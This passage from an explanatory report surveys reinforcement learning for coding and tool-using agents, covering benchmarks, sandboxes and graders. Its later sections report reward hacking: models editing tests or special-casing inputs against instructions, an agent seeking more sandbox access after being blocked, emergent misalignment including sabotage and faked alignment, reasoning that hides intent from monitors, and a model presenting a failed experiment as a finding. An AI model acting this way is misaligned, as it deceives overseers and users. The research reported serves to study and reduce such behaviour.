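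Composer 2's improvement over Kimi K2.5 varied widely between tests. In results from March 2026, it gained 25 points on CursorBench, a private benchmark built from the work of Cursor's own engineers, and 14 on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored 73.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% on that test in Cursor's set-up, but its developers reported 73.0%. Part of the gain probably came from practice with Cursor's tools. CWM showed a similar effect, solving 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified problems with the tools it had trained on and at most 42.6% in two other teams' set-ups.

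Private benchmarks have their own advantages. The median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, and its description is much shorter. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after it found that leading models could reproduce the original fixes from memory. SWE-bench Verified scores are still useful for comparing versions of one model but are a poor guide to the state of the art.

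In a rollout of hundreds of thousands of tokens, a single mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct such mistakes directly. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next tokens. It then trains the model, without the hint, towards those new probabilities. This is on-policy distillation with the model as its own teacher, and it affects only the turn where the mistake happened.

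Once the model was solving most of its training problems, Cursor needed harder ones and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. For some of these tasks, an agent removed a feature from a working project without breaking the rest. The model then had to rebuild the feature, and the project's original tests checked the result. However, the model sometimes found traces of the deleted code in leftover files.

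### Training without the agent loop

Models can be trained to repair code without a sandbox. In the agentless method, the model gets the bug report and the relevant code in one prompt and writes a fix in one response. Yang and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 this way for 40 to 50 steps. Most of the projects had no working sandbox, so another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the fixes.

They then tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, both without the loop and as an agent using OpenHands, a standard set of tools. The agentless score rose from 41.9% to 44.3%. The agent's score rose from 49.8% to 50.8%, and its chance of solving a problem at least once in four attempts rose from 64.2% to 65.0%. The agent's one-point gain is only five problems out of 500, so it could be partly luck. But an earlier experiment gave some support, because adding agentless examples to the fine-tuning data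 also raised the agent's score by one point, from 48.9% to 49.9%. Writing a good fix is part of an agent's job, so it makes sense that practising it alone would help a little.

Yang and colleagues also trained the model inside the loop, with real tests as the reward. It made 64 attempts at each task, with up to 200 turns per attempt. The finished model scored 50.2%, no higher than the 50.8% reported after agentless training. The two figures may come from different test runs, but they show no sign of a large benefit from the more compute-intensive method in this case.

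### Proof checkers

Tests check only a sample of what a program does. The hidden tests for the calendar bug might cover a dozen dates, and a repair could pass them all but still fail on another. A proof checker such as Lean checks the entire proof. A mathematician states a theorem in Lean's formal language and writes the proof as a kind of program, which Lean accepts only if every step follows from its rules and nothing is missing. Lean therefore gives no credit to a proof with a wrong step, whereas an answer check can give full credit to a wrong list of primes that happens to add up to 77. Lean also reports where the proof failed, while a failed test may give little idea of which edit caused the problem.

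The drawback is that someone has to translate each problem into Lean. If the translation is wrong, the model can earn its reward by proving the wrong theorem. For most software, nobody has written down exactly what the program should do in every case, so there is no theorem to prove. Meta included Lean material in CWM's mid-training, but its reinforcement learning relied on tests and final answers.

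Proofs in ordinary language don't have to be translated into a formal language, but they need a grader. When Yang and colleagues had a language model grade DeepSeek-Math-V2's proofs on a hard set of problems, it gave an average of 73.8%, while human experts had given 61.9%. The researchers got closer to the human figure, with an average of 57.7%, by grading each proof 64 times and giving it zero if any of the grades was zero.

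### Slow tests, sandboxes and uneven attempts

Checking a mathematical answer usually takes a fraction of a second, but running code can take much longer. When Nemotron-Cascade 2 was trained on contest programming, each training step involved 2,048 test runs, which took 427 seconds on 384 processor cores. That is about 80 seconds of one core's time for each program.

Repository tasks also need a separate sandbox for every attempt. Cursor gives each attempt its own virtual machine with a browser, and manages hundreds of thousands of these machines in a single cluster, which can start more than 500 per second. Cursor also saves snapshots of the machines so it can resume a long attempt after a failure, and routes all their internet traffic through a filter. Building the sandboxes is also a large job. Meta made more than 35,000, partly by having an agent install each project and partly by reusing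 the automated build instructions that projects keep on GitHub.

Attempts also differ greatly in length. One repair might take five turns and another 128, and if training waits for the slowest, many chips sit idle. Meta and Cursor use some chips to generate attempts continuously while others train the model. The generating chips receive new parameters even in the middle of an attempt, so its first and last tokens can come from different versions of the model. Meta discards an attempt if its latest tokens come from a version more than 100 updates old. Yang and colleagues generated every batch with the current model, which is more stable but involves more waiting. They reduced the waiting by training on one kind of task at a time, or on tasks with similar lengths and checking times.

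Length can skew the update as well, because long attempts fail more often. Suppose three successful attempts have 10,000 tokens each and three failed ones have 100,000. With rewards of 1 and −1, the plain average is 0, so training lowers the probability of ten times as many tokens as it raises, with equal weight on each token. Meta weights the average by length instead, which gives about −0.82. Subtracting this from each reward gives the successful attempts an advantage of +1.82 and the failed ones −0.18, so the advantages sum to zero across all the tokens.

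*SWE-World* (2026) proposes replacing much of this machinery with a model like CWM. A simple sandbox still handles reading and editing files, but when the agent runs a program, a trained model predicts its output. Another model replaces the hidden tests. It writes a test report and sets the reward. This would save most of the resources needed to run code, but the reward would come from a neural network, which the agent could learn to exploit.

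## Training models to use tools over many steps

An agent repairing software alternates between reasoning and running commands. The same loop works with other tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or an airline's booking system. Developers now train models on this loop with the reinforcement learning methods they first used for mathematics.

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance project, shows the difference a tool can make on one competition problem. The problem asks for the greatest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. Before training, the model worked out the remainders without code and answered 5624. That number has the right property, but 5694 is greater and has it too, because 2 and 9 leave the same remainder when divided by 7. After training, the model wrote a short program that tried the digits from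 9 downwards and found 5694.

The model only writes text. When it finishes a block of code, the software running the model pauses generation, executes the code in a sandbox, and adds the output or error message to the text. The model then continues writing with that result in its context.

### From prompts to training

ReAct, from 2022, made this pattern popular without any training, using prompts that had a model alternate between a thought, an action and an observation of the result. Toolformer, from 2023, used supervised fine-tuning. A model inserted possible calls to tools such as a calculator into ordinary text, and the researchers kept the calls whose results lowered the loss on the words that followed, then fine-tuned the model on the resulting text. The model learned when a single call would help, but not how to use one tool's result as the input to another.

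Prompting a model to use tools without training it to do so can make it perform worse. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave tools to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without such training, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 52.6% to 45.5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, its score fell from 90.2% to 64.6%.

### Learning to search

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search engine. The engine searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returned three passages for each query. The training questions came from two datasets, including HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model received no reward for searching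 or for writing good queries, so it had to learn when searching helped from the final-answer reward alone.

The retrieved passages become part of the rollout, although the model didn't write them. If training treated them like the rest, a successful attempt would make the model more likely to write those Wikipedia passages itself. A failed attempt would make it less likely to write them, even if they were accurate. Jin and colleagues therefore exclude the passages from the update, which is called loss masking. In simplified form, the objective for one attempt is

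J = Σₜ Iₜ · min(rₜ·Aₜ, clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aₜ) / Σₜ Iₜ

The mask Iₜ is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a retrieved one, and the other symbols mean the same as in GRPO. If an attempt contains 300 tokens from the model and 1,500 from Wikipedia, then without the mask five-sixths of the terms would be for Wikipedia's text, and each of the model's own tokens would have a sixth of the weight it has with the mask. The masked passages stay in the model's context, so it can still base its next step on them.

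The table shows average scores for the 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions.

| Method | Exact answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 18.1 |
| Alternate reasoning and searching, prompted only | 23.9 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6 |
| Retrieve passages once, then answer | 30.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with search, no masking | 34.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with search and masking | 43.1 |

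Jin and colleagues report a 41% relative improvement, from 30.4% to 43.1%. Part of that gain comes from a change of starting model. The untrained methods used the chat version of Qwen because base models don't follow instructions well enough, but the best trained result started from the base model. The chat version reached 38.5% after the same training, so training added about 8 points when the starting model was the same. The smaller model gained less, rising from 27.0% with a single retrieval to 30.3% or 32.5%, depending on the version.

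During the first 100 training steps, the responses became much shorter as the model dropped filler words. After that, the model searched more often, and its reward and the length of its attempts rose together. The main results came from training with PPO, the predecessor of GRPO. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps, and the 7-billion-parameter base model scored only 35.0% with it. The chat version did slightly better with GRPO than with PPO, so neither algorithm was clearly better.

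### Learning to calculate with code

Feng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use Python when solving math problems. They began with ordinary reasoning traces and had a language model replace calculations done by hand with code and its output. They discarded traces with wrong answers, fine-tuned the model on the rest, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. They gave no extra reward for code that ran successfully, to avoid encouraging pointless programs. They also excluded the interpreter's output from the training loss.

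| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Alibaba's own | 26.7% | not reported |
| Text traces, then 1,080 steps of reinforcement learning without code | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Traces with code, no reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Traces with code, then 400 steps of reinforcement learning with code | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The 27-point gap between the two reinforcement learning runs on AIME 2024 probably exaggerates the value of the tool, because other teams' text-only runs scored higher than the one in this comparison. DeepSeek reached 47% and the DAPO team 50% with the base version of the same model.

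Feng and colleagues also applied their method to DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model. The trained model scored 72.5% on AIME 2024, about the same as the 72.6% DeepSeek had reported for the distilled model without tools. The model seems to have improved on the 2025 exam, where it scored 54.3% after training, compared with the 46.7% that *CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) lists for the distilled model.

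A tool seems to help most when a model reasons poorly without it. Xu and colleagues trained two smaller models with reinforcement learning, with and without Python. On AIME 2024, Python raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 15.4% to 40.2%. The newer Qwen3-4B, already much stronger at mathematics, improved only from 64.0% to 66.7% with Python, though it gained 6 points on the 2025 exam.

By the end of training, nearly 98% of the responses from Feng and colleagues' model contained code. The programs were almost five times as long as at the start of training and came earlier in the response than they had then. The average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, since a few lines of code can replace pages of arithmetic.

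The model also learned to repair its own programs. In one attempt, its code crashed because the function "greedy" was undefined, so the model defined it and ran the code again. Feng and colleagues call this behaviour emergent because they had provided no examples meant to teach it. But reasoning traces often contain corrections in ordinary language, so the model may just have extended an existing habit to code.

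### One reward for many decisions

An agent may make dozens of tool calls before it gets a single reward. GRPO gives equal credit to a useful query and a useless one in the same successful attempt.

The more useful query should have a higher average advantage over many attempts, but the number needed can be large. Suppose half of a model's attempts open with a broad query and succeed 40% of the time, while the other half open with a narrow query and succeed 60% of the time. Each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the narrow query averages +0.2 and the broad one −0.2. It takes about 100 attempts to distinguish that difference from chance. If the success rates were 48% and 52%, it would take about 2,500. Most single decisions in a long task probably make a difference closer to the smaller one.

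PPO can in principle assign credit more precisely. If its reward-predicting network is accurate, the network's estimate can rise when a search result makes success more likely, and PPO can then credit the query that produced the result.

*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking only the final answer is too coarse for tool use, because a model may have to choose among several tools and fill in different parameters for each. The good results of *Search-R1* and *ReTool* don't refute this, because their models each had one tool, whose only input was a query or a program.

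### Failed code in the record

Errors make the credit problem worse. If a model writes a program that crashes, then fixes it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the broken code along with the fix. The broken code and the error message also stay in the context, where they take up space and can mislead later reasoning.

When developers reward each call that runs without an error, agents tend to pursue successful calls for their own sake. Generating twice as many attempts and keeping the cleanest would lengthen a step that already takes more than 80% of the time in this kind of training.

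When a program crashes, Xu and colleagues have the model read the error and try up to three times to correct the program. If a correction works, the system edits the record of the attempt as though the model had written the working version first. It keeps the original reasoning if the two programs are similar and replaces it if they differ substantially. Because the model wrote the correction after reading an error message that the edited record leaves out, the system also recalculates how likely the model would be to write that correction given the edited record.

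With Qwen3-4B, this raised the AIME 2024 score from 66.7% to 72.7% and the AIME 2025 score from 59.4% to 67.1%, with the same editing used during the test. Without editing, the trained model scored 72.1% and 64.6%, so it had learned most of the improvement. The gain on the 2025 exam still looks fragile, because ordinary training at a lower learning rate reached 63.3%, only about a point below the method's score without editing. On recent LiveCodeBench problems, the method made almost no difference (26.6% to 26.8%).

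A model trained only on examples without errors may also lose its ability to recover from them. Xu and colleagues therefore left 30% of the attempts unedited for Qwen2.5-7B. They also tried using the discarded code as examples of what to avoid, but this didn't help.

Agents also get stuck after training. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, examined 1,350 attempts at fixing software bugs and found agents repeating failed commands or persisting with approaches that had stopped working. One agent ran the same search three times in a row, then switched to running tests after a short reminder. Agents changed course after 62 to 91% of justified reminders like this one, but the number of bugs they fixed barely changed. Agents may therefore repeat themselves mostly because they don't know how to fix the bug, in which case training them not to would gain little.

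### Needless calls

A model that always has tools during training can learn to use them on questions it could answer without them. A fixed penalty for every call would discourage this, but it would also discourage calls on hard problems, where the model needs them.

Chen and colleagues make the charge depend on difficulty. For each question, the model makes 16 attempts, and the system blocks tools in at least two of them to see whether the model can manage without. The reward R for an attempt then becomes

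R′ = [d + (1 − d) · e^−(c − m)] · R

Here d is the share of attempts that failed, c is the number of calls in this attempt, and m is the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt. Suppose one attempt succeeded with no calls, so m is 0, and another reached the right answer with two calls. If 12 of the 16 attempts were correct, the two-call attempt's reward drops from 1 to 0.35. If two were correct, it drops only to 0.89, so the model can keep experimenting with tools on hard questions.

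Chen and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way made 18% fewer tool calls than one trained with GRPO and scored 7% higher, both in relative terms. In correct attempts, their method also gives more weight to tokens the model was unsure of, which accounts for part of the increase in score. The reduction in calls came entirely from factual questions, where the average fell from 2.87 to 2.08, while in mathematics it rose from 0.96 to 0.99.

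The result on GSM8K is the least convincing. The original model solved 90.2% of these problems without tools, yet the trained model still made about one tool call per problem and scored 92.0%, possibly because the tool-free attempts came from a prompt that forbade tools. The model may have learned to solve easy problems without tools when told to, but not by default. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain too few easy questions to measure tool overuse properly.

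### Habits tied to one interface

A model can also come to depend on the exact tools and formats it trained with. Meta's CWM, for instance, fixed considerably fewer bugs in other teams' set-ups than with its own tools. The *Search-R1* and *ReTool* models each learned a single format for calling a single tool, so changing that format could well cause a similar drop.

One possible remedy is to run the same tasks through several interfaces during training. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026, describes a system that makes this easier. The company, which provides computing and software for training, keeps the tasks separate from the program that runs the agent loop, so developers can change one without rebuilding the other. Its search tasks mostly contain only questions and scoring rules, and developers supply their own search tool. How much varying the interface helps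 still needs to be tested.

### Where the tasks come from

Pretraining could draw on the whole web, but no comparable collection existed of tasks with tools and reliable ways to check the results. Developers build these tasks themselves, generate them from existing material, adapt real software or buy them.

A developer might build a small simulated calendar service, fill it with invented appointments, and give the agent functions for listing, moving and cancelling them. The agent then gets a request, such as to move Thursday's dental appointment to the next free morning. When it finishes, a program compares the calendar's database with the correct end state. The agent can use any sequence of steps to reach that state, but it fails if it also moves an unrelated appointment. Developers can reset the service after every attempt and run thousands of copies without affecting real customers.

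**Generated tasks.** Programs and language models can turn existing material into large numbers of tasks. Terminal-Lego, for example, contains about 13,800 command-line tasks made from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. Each has a hidden test and a reference solution, and the creators kept only tasks that passed an automatic check. WideSeek, a set of search tasks, includes questions whose answer is a complete table of facts. It scores each cell separately, so a partly correct table earns partial credit.

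Developers can also build tasks from the history of public code projects, though most of that history is unusable. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe a pipeline that turned 450,000 proposed code changes into 21,336 tasks. They report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2, and that the developers of Kimi can run more than 10,000 environments at once. Other companies package existing programs, such as spreadsheets and browsers, so that an agent can operate them and a checker can inspect the result.

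Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling training environments in January 2026. A copy of a commercial website often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. Even 500 copies at that price would total only $10 million, and developers can reuse them for later models. According to the analysts, Anthropic worked with more than a dozen suppliers, while OpenAI bought from fewer but spent more on data overall. Doctors, lawyers and finance professionals write many of the specialist tasks and define what counts as success. Most suppliers sell under exclusive contracts, so outsiders can't inspect these environments or check the analysts' estimates.

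Public collections have also grown. Prime Intellect has used bounties and a residency programme to collect more than 400 environments from outside contributors. The company says in *Own Your Intelligence* that it also worked with NVIDIA on 2,500 office tasks for training Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Prime Intellect's July 2026 release brought together 23 sets of about 365,000 tasks, roughly 198,000 in software engineering, 137,600 in search and 28,600 on the command line. Nearly all came from datasets that other groups had already published. The company's main contribution was to make them run in one system and test whether they worked.

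The tests for a usable coding task should fail if the agent does nothing and pass once someone applies the reference fix. Of the 4,703 training tasks in one multilingual set, only 2,232 passed these checks. Another set shrank from 32,079 tasks to 6,275 after checks and other filtering, yet the headline total of 365,000 tasks counts all 32,079. The total also includes benchmarks that developers normally reserve for testing, so the number of good training tasks is well below it.

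### Does variety help with unfamiliar tools?

Developers buy environments in many fields partly because they expect the skills a model learns to carry over to tools it has never used. A large number of tasks isn't enough to test this, because the tasks may cover only a few kinds of work. Prime Intellect's release, for example, covers three.

The experiments on search give some evidence that training transfers to new questions. Jin and colleagues trained on two sets of questions and tested on those two and five others. Compared with retrieving passages once, the best 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 13.3 points on the familiar sets and almost as much, 12.5 points, on the unfamiliar ones. But the tool, the format and the copy of Wikipedia were the same throughout, so the result is little evidence of transfer to a new tool. CWM's lower scores in other teams' set-ups suggest that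 such transfer is much harder, even when the underlying work is identical.

Some evidence also suggests that variety itself helps. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which models became more robust after fine-tuning on records from several tasks and prompting methods. That work used imitation, though, and Qian and colleagues report that imitation generalises poorly to unfamiliar or complex tool use. None of these studies tested the effect of variety directly, by changing how many different tools a model practised with while keeping the number of tasks and the training compute fixed, and then measuring its performance on tools absent from training. Variety probably helps, because a model that has seen many interfaces is less likely to rely on the details of one, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

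The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) warns that adding many different agent tasks often makes a model forget reasoning skills it already had. The Chinese company Kuaishou included tool use, coding and search in the pretraining of Keye-VL-2.0, which also handles images and video. Because of this risk, Kuaishou trained specialist teachers and used on-policy distillation to combine their skills in one model.

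## When the check is wrong or missing

An answer key, a test suite or a comparison of two databases only approximates what a developer wants. If an attempt can score well without doing the task, reinforcement learning makes such attempts more common. This reward hacking is older than language models. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm earned it by flipping the block upside down.

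### A weak test suite

Suppose a developer wants a function that returns the median of a list, which is the middle value once the numbers are in order. The developer writes three tests: 1, 2, 3 should give 2; 5, 7, 9 should give 7; and 4, 4, 4 should give 4. A program that computes the average passes all three, and so does one that returns the middle item without sorting. For the list 9, 1, 2 the median is 2, but the first program returns 4 and the second returns 1.

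Now suppose 95% of a model's attempts sort the list and 5% compute the average. Sorting takes more code, so a fifth of the sorting programs contain a bug that the tests catch, while the averaging programs always pass. The developer fine-tunes the model on the attempts that passed, has it write new ones, and repeats. The odds of averaging rather than sorting grow by a quarter each round.

| Rounds of training | Compute the average | Pass the tests | Are correct |
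|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 81% | 76% |
| 10 | 33% | 87% | 54% |
| 20 | 82% | 96% | 14% |

The measured score rises throughout, while the share of correct programs falls sharply. A real model would also get better at sorting, which would slow the decline. But even if its sorting programs became perfect, the averaging programs would still pass just as often, so training would not push the model away from them.

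A fourth test with an unsorted list would fix this example. In larger tasks, the developer usually doesn't know which test is missing. Patel and AJ note that engineers often find the bug in an environment only after the agent has exploited it.

### How often models exploit their tests

Cheating is hard to count because a program that games its tests looks like a success. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by using tasks that could not be passed honestly. They had a language model alter the tests in LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench tasks so that the tests contradicted the written description. In one version, a single expected value was wrong, and in the other, two tests required different results from the same input. The models could read and edit the tests but were instructed to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any attempt that passed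 must have broken the instructions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong value and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. On the short LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong value in the tests, it passed only 2.9%. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

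Cheating rates depended heavily on the set-up. With contradictory LiveCodeBench tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. A similar instruction helped much less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time under a looser prompt and 54% under a strict one. Letting the model end the task by flagging it for a person worked better on SWE-bench, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

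Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, though not from cheating in other ways. Allowing repeated tries with feedback raised honest success from 80% to 83% and cheating from 33% to 38% across all the models.

These percentages describe what models do when they cannot complete a task honestly, so they overstate how often the same models would cheat on ordinary work. But this situation does arise in training, where many tasks are too hard for the model at first. Meta showed CWM the hidden tests for its hardest tasks, which let the model start learning from those tasks but also let it write code just to pass those tests.

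Developers have reduced the problem but not solved it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was known for changing tests instead of fixing its code, and Patel and AJ report that Anthropic cut this behaviour significantly in Claude 4 through better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring. Zhong and colleagues also found less cheating in the newer Claude models than in 3.7 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company checked Claude Mythos Preview's environments before training and fixed many faults. It knows that some got through, but hasn't measured how many the process misses. Its staff also monitored the model's attempts during training and saw familiar kinds of reward hacking, as well as cases where the model tried to gain more access to its sandbox after being blocked. Anthropic concludes that it has mitigated the direct effects of reward hacking but not eliminated them.

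### Effects beyond the task

A model that learns to cheat on tests in training may also cheat on tests in use. Anthropic also worries that the habit could spread into different and more dangerous behaviour. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models and knew to be exploitable.

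The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at the same point in training it began to do worse on tests unrelated to whether its code passed. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

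As one remedy, the researchers added a line to the training prompts saying that exploiting the environment was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This is probably because a model that cheats against instructions also learns to be the kind of model that ignores instructions, and giving it permission to cheat prevents it from learning this. Anthropic now uses this method, called inoculation prompting, as a backup for its other safeguards.

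The study shows that the spread can happen, but it doesn't establish that it happens in normal training, because the researchers deliberately chose exploitable environments and taught the model about cheating beforehand. Anthropic says that small changes to its real training process haven't readily produced a model with coherent or subtle bad aims. It adds that the models in this work were much less capable than Mythos Preview, so the finding is less reassuring for models that capable.

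### Penalising the reasoning text

A model that plans to cheat often writes the plan down in its reasoning. If a second model monitors the trace and subtracts reward when it finds such a plan, training can teach the first model to cheat without mentioning it, because the penalty depends on what the trace says. Suppose a successful hack gets a reward of 1 and the monitor subtracts 1 if the reasoning mentions cheating. On a task that is too hard for the model, an honest attempt gets 0, and so does a hack with the plan written out. A hack with no mention of the plan gets 1, so training favours it over both.

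In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught many more hacks on coding tasks when it had access to the model's reasoning than when it had only the model's actions. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training helped, but with more of it, the model kept hacking and its reasoning no longer showed the intent to hack. This made the monitor much less useful.

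Many developers read reasoning traces to find faulty environments but are reluctant to reward or penalize the traces themselves. DeepSeek did, though, reward R1 for reasoning in a single language. A reward for style puts less pressure on a model to hide its plans than a penalty for stating them, but it is unclear how much pressure is safe.

Reading the transcripts can miss cheating even without such training. In *ImpossibleBench*, model-based monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks.

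### Rubrics and model judges

Essays, advice and research plans have no answer key. The usual substitute is a rubric, a list of things a good response should or shouldn't do, together with a language model that acts as judge. Imagine a user who writes that their father's face has suddenly drooped on one side. A doctor might write this rubric:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +5 |
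| Asks them to note when the symptoms began | +3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 |
| Suggests waiting to see if it passes | −4 |

The judge reads a response and decides which items apply. A plainly worded response that urges calling an ambulance gets 7 of the 10 available points, for a reward of 0.7. One that is also plainly worded and asks about the time, but suggests waiting, gets 0.1. Training then proceeds as it does in mathematics, comparing each response to the others in its group.

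OpenAI recruited more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for HealthBench, its set of medical conversations. HealthBench is a test, but Patel and AJ argue that reinforcement learning can improve anything a judge can measure. Alibaba used fixed rules, judges with a reference answer, and judges without one to train Qwen3 in over 20 subject areas.

Training on a judge's scores will improve the measured quality, but it also rewards the model for whatever the judge gets wrong. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small differences, so a judge's slight preference for long essays can dominate the update when the essays are otherwise equally good. This is one reason Cursor leaves out the division.

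GPT-4o became sycophantic when OpenAI trained it on users' preferences, partly because people tend to reward agreement. Judges can also be too lenient, as Yang and colleagues found when a model graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. A rubric limits the judge's discretion by listing specific points to check. However, it can't list everything that makes an essay good, and a model can satisfy each point while the essay as a whole gets worse.

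### A trained proof grader

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language fall between these cases. A program can't check them, but experts mostly agree on whether a proof is correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs, then used that grader to train a model to write them.

The grader's training data started with 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. An existing DeepSeek model wrote attempts, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor gaps got 0.5, and one with a fatal error got 0. Reinforcement learning then trained the grader to list a proof's faults and score it. The reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the grader's score and the expert's, provided the grader's output followed the required format.

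A grader could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the correct score of 0, even if it invented the faults that justified the score. To prevent this, the researchers had experts score the grader's written analyses and trained a second grader to judge whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score. On proofs set aside for testing, the second grader's average score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before.

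The proof writer had its own weakness. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the grader easily found errors. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded honest assessment too:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis)

A proof that deserves 0 earns no reward if the writer claims it is perfect, but earns 0.24 if the writer admits the error and explains it well. For a proof worth 0.5, an honest assessment raises the reward from at most 0.50 to 0.62. A correct proof that the writer recognises as correct earns 1, so the best strategy is to find and repair any faults before answering.

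As the writer improved, its errors became subtler and the grader needed harder examples. Experts could label only so many of these, so the researchers had the grader analyse each new proof many times and had the second grader check every fault it reported. If the second grader confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received 1. Unclear cases went to an expert or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

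For the hardest contests, the finished model first wrote 64 proofs of each problem and graded each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones to address the criticisms, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

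These expert grades are better evidence than the same work's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where DeepSeek's own grader decided which model had written the better proofs. Repeated grading can't catch an error that the model is unable to recognise, because the same model writes the proof and runs all 64 checks. It works better on errors that the model sometimes recognises. If each check has an independent 10% chance of finding an error, the chance that all 64 miss it is about 0.1%.

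The method depends mainly on agreement about what counts as a fault, which is harder to reach for essays and advice. Shao and colleagues could build on experts who agreed about this for proofs, where checking a reported fault is also easier than finding it. For example, two good editors may disagree about whether an essay's opening is faulty.

### From training tasks to ordinary work

Missing checks would matter less if skill in mathematics and programming carried over to everything else. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle could keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, answered that models might become extremely good at anything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but never generalise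 well enough for that skill to matter much elsewhere. Millidge considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that this was the most likely obstacle. He emphasised that a model may write far more code than a person, but researchers don't become a hundred times more productive, because the model's weaker judgement and limited ability to check itself are bottlenecks.

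Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap using tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, from October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models were given 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt at each task without help. Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results.

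*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its staff. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back all of this work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded with information to communicate much, while an Epoch designer drew a clean one.

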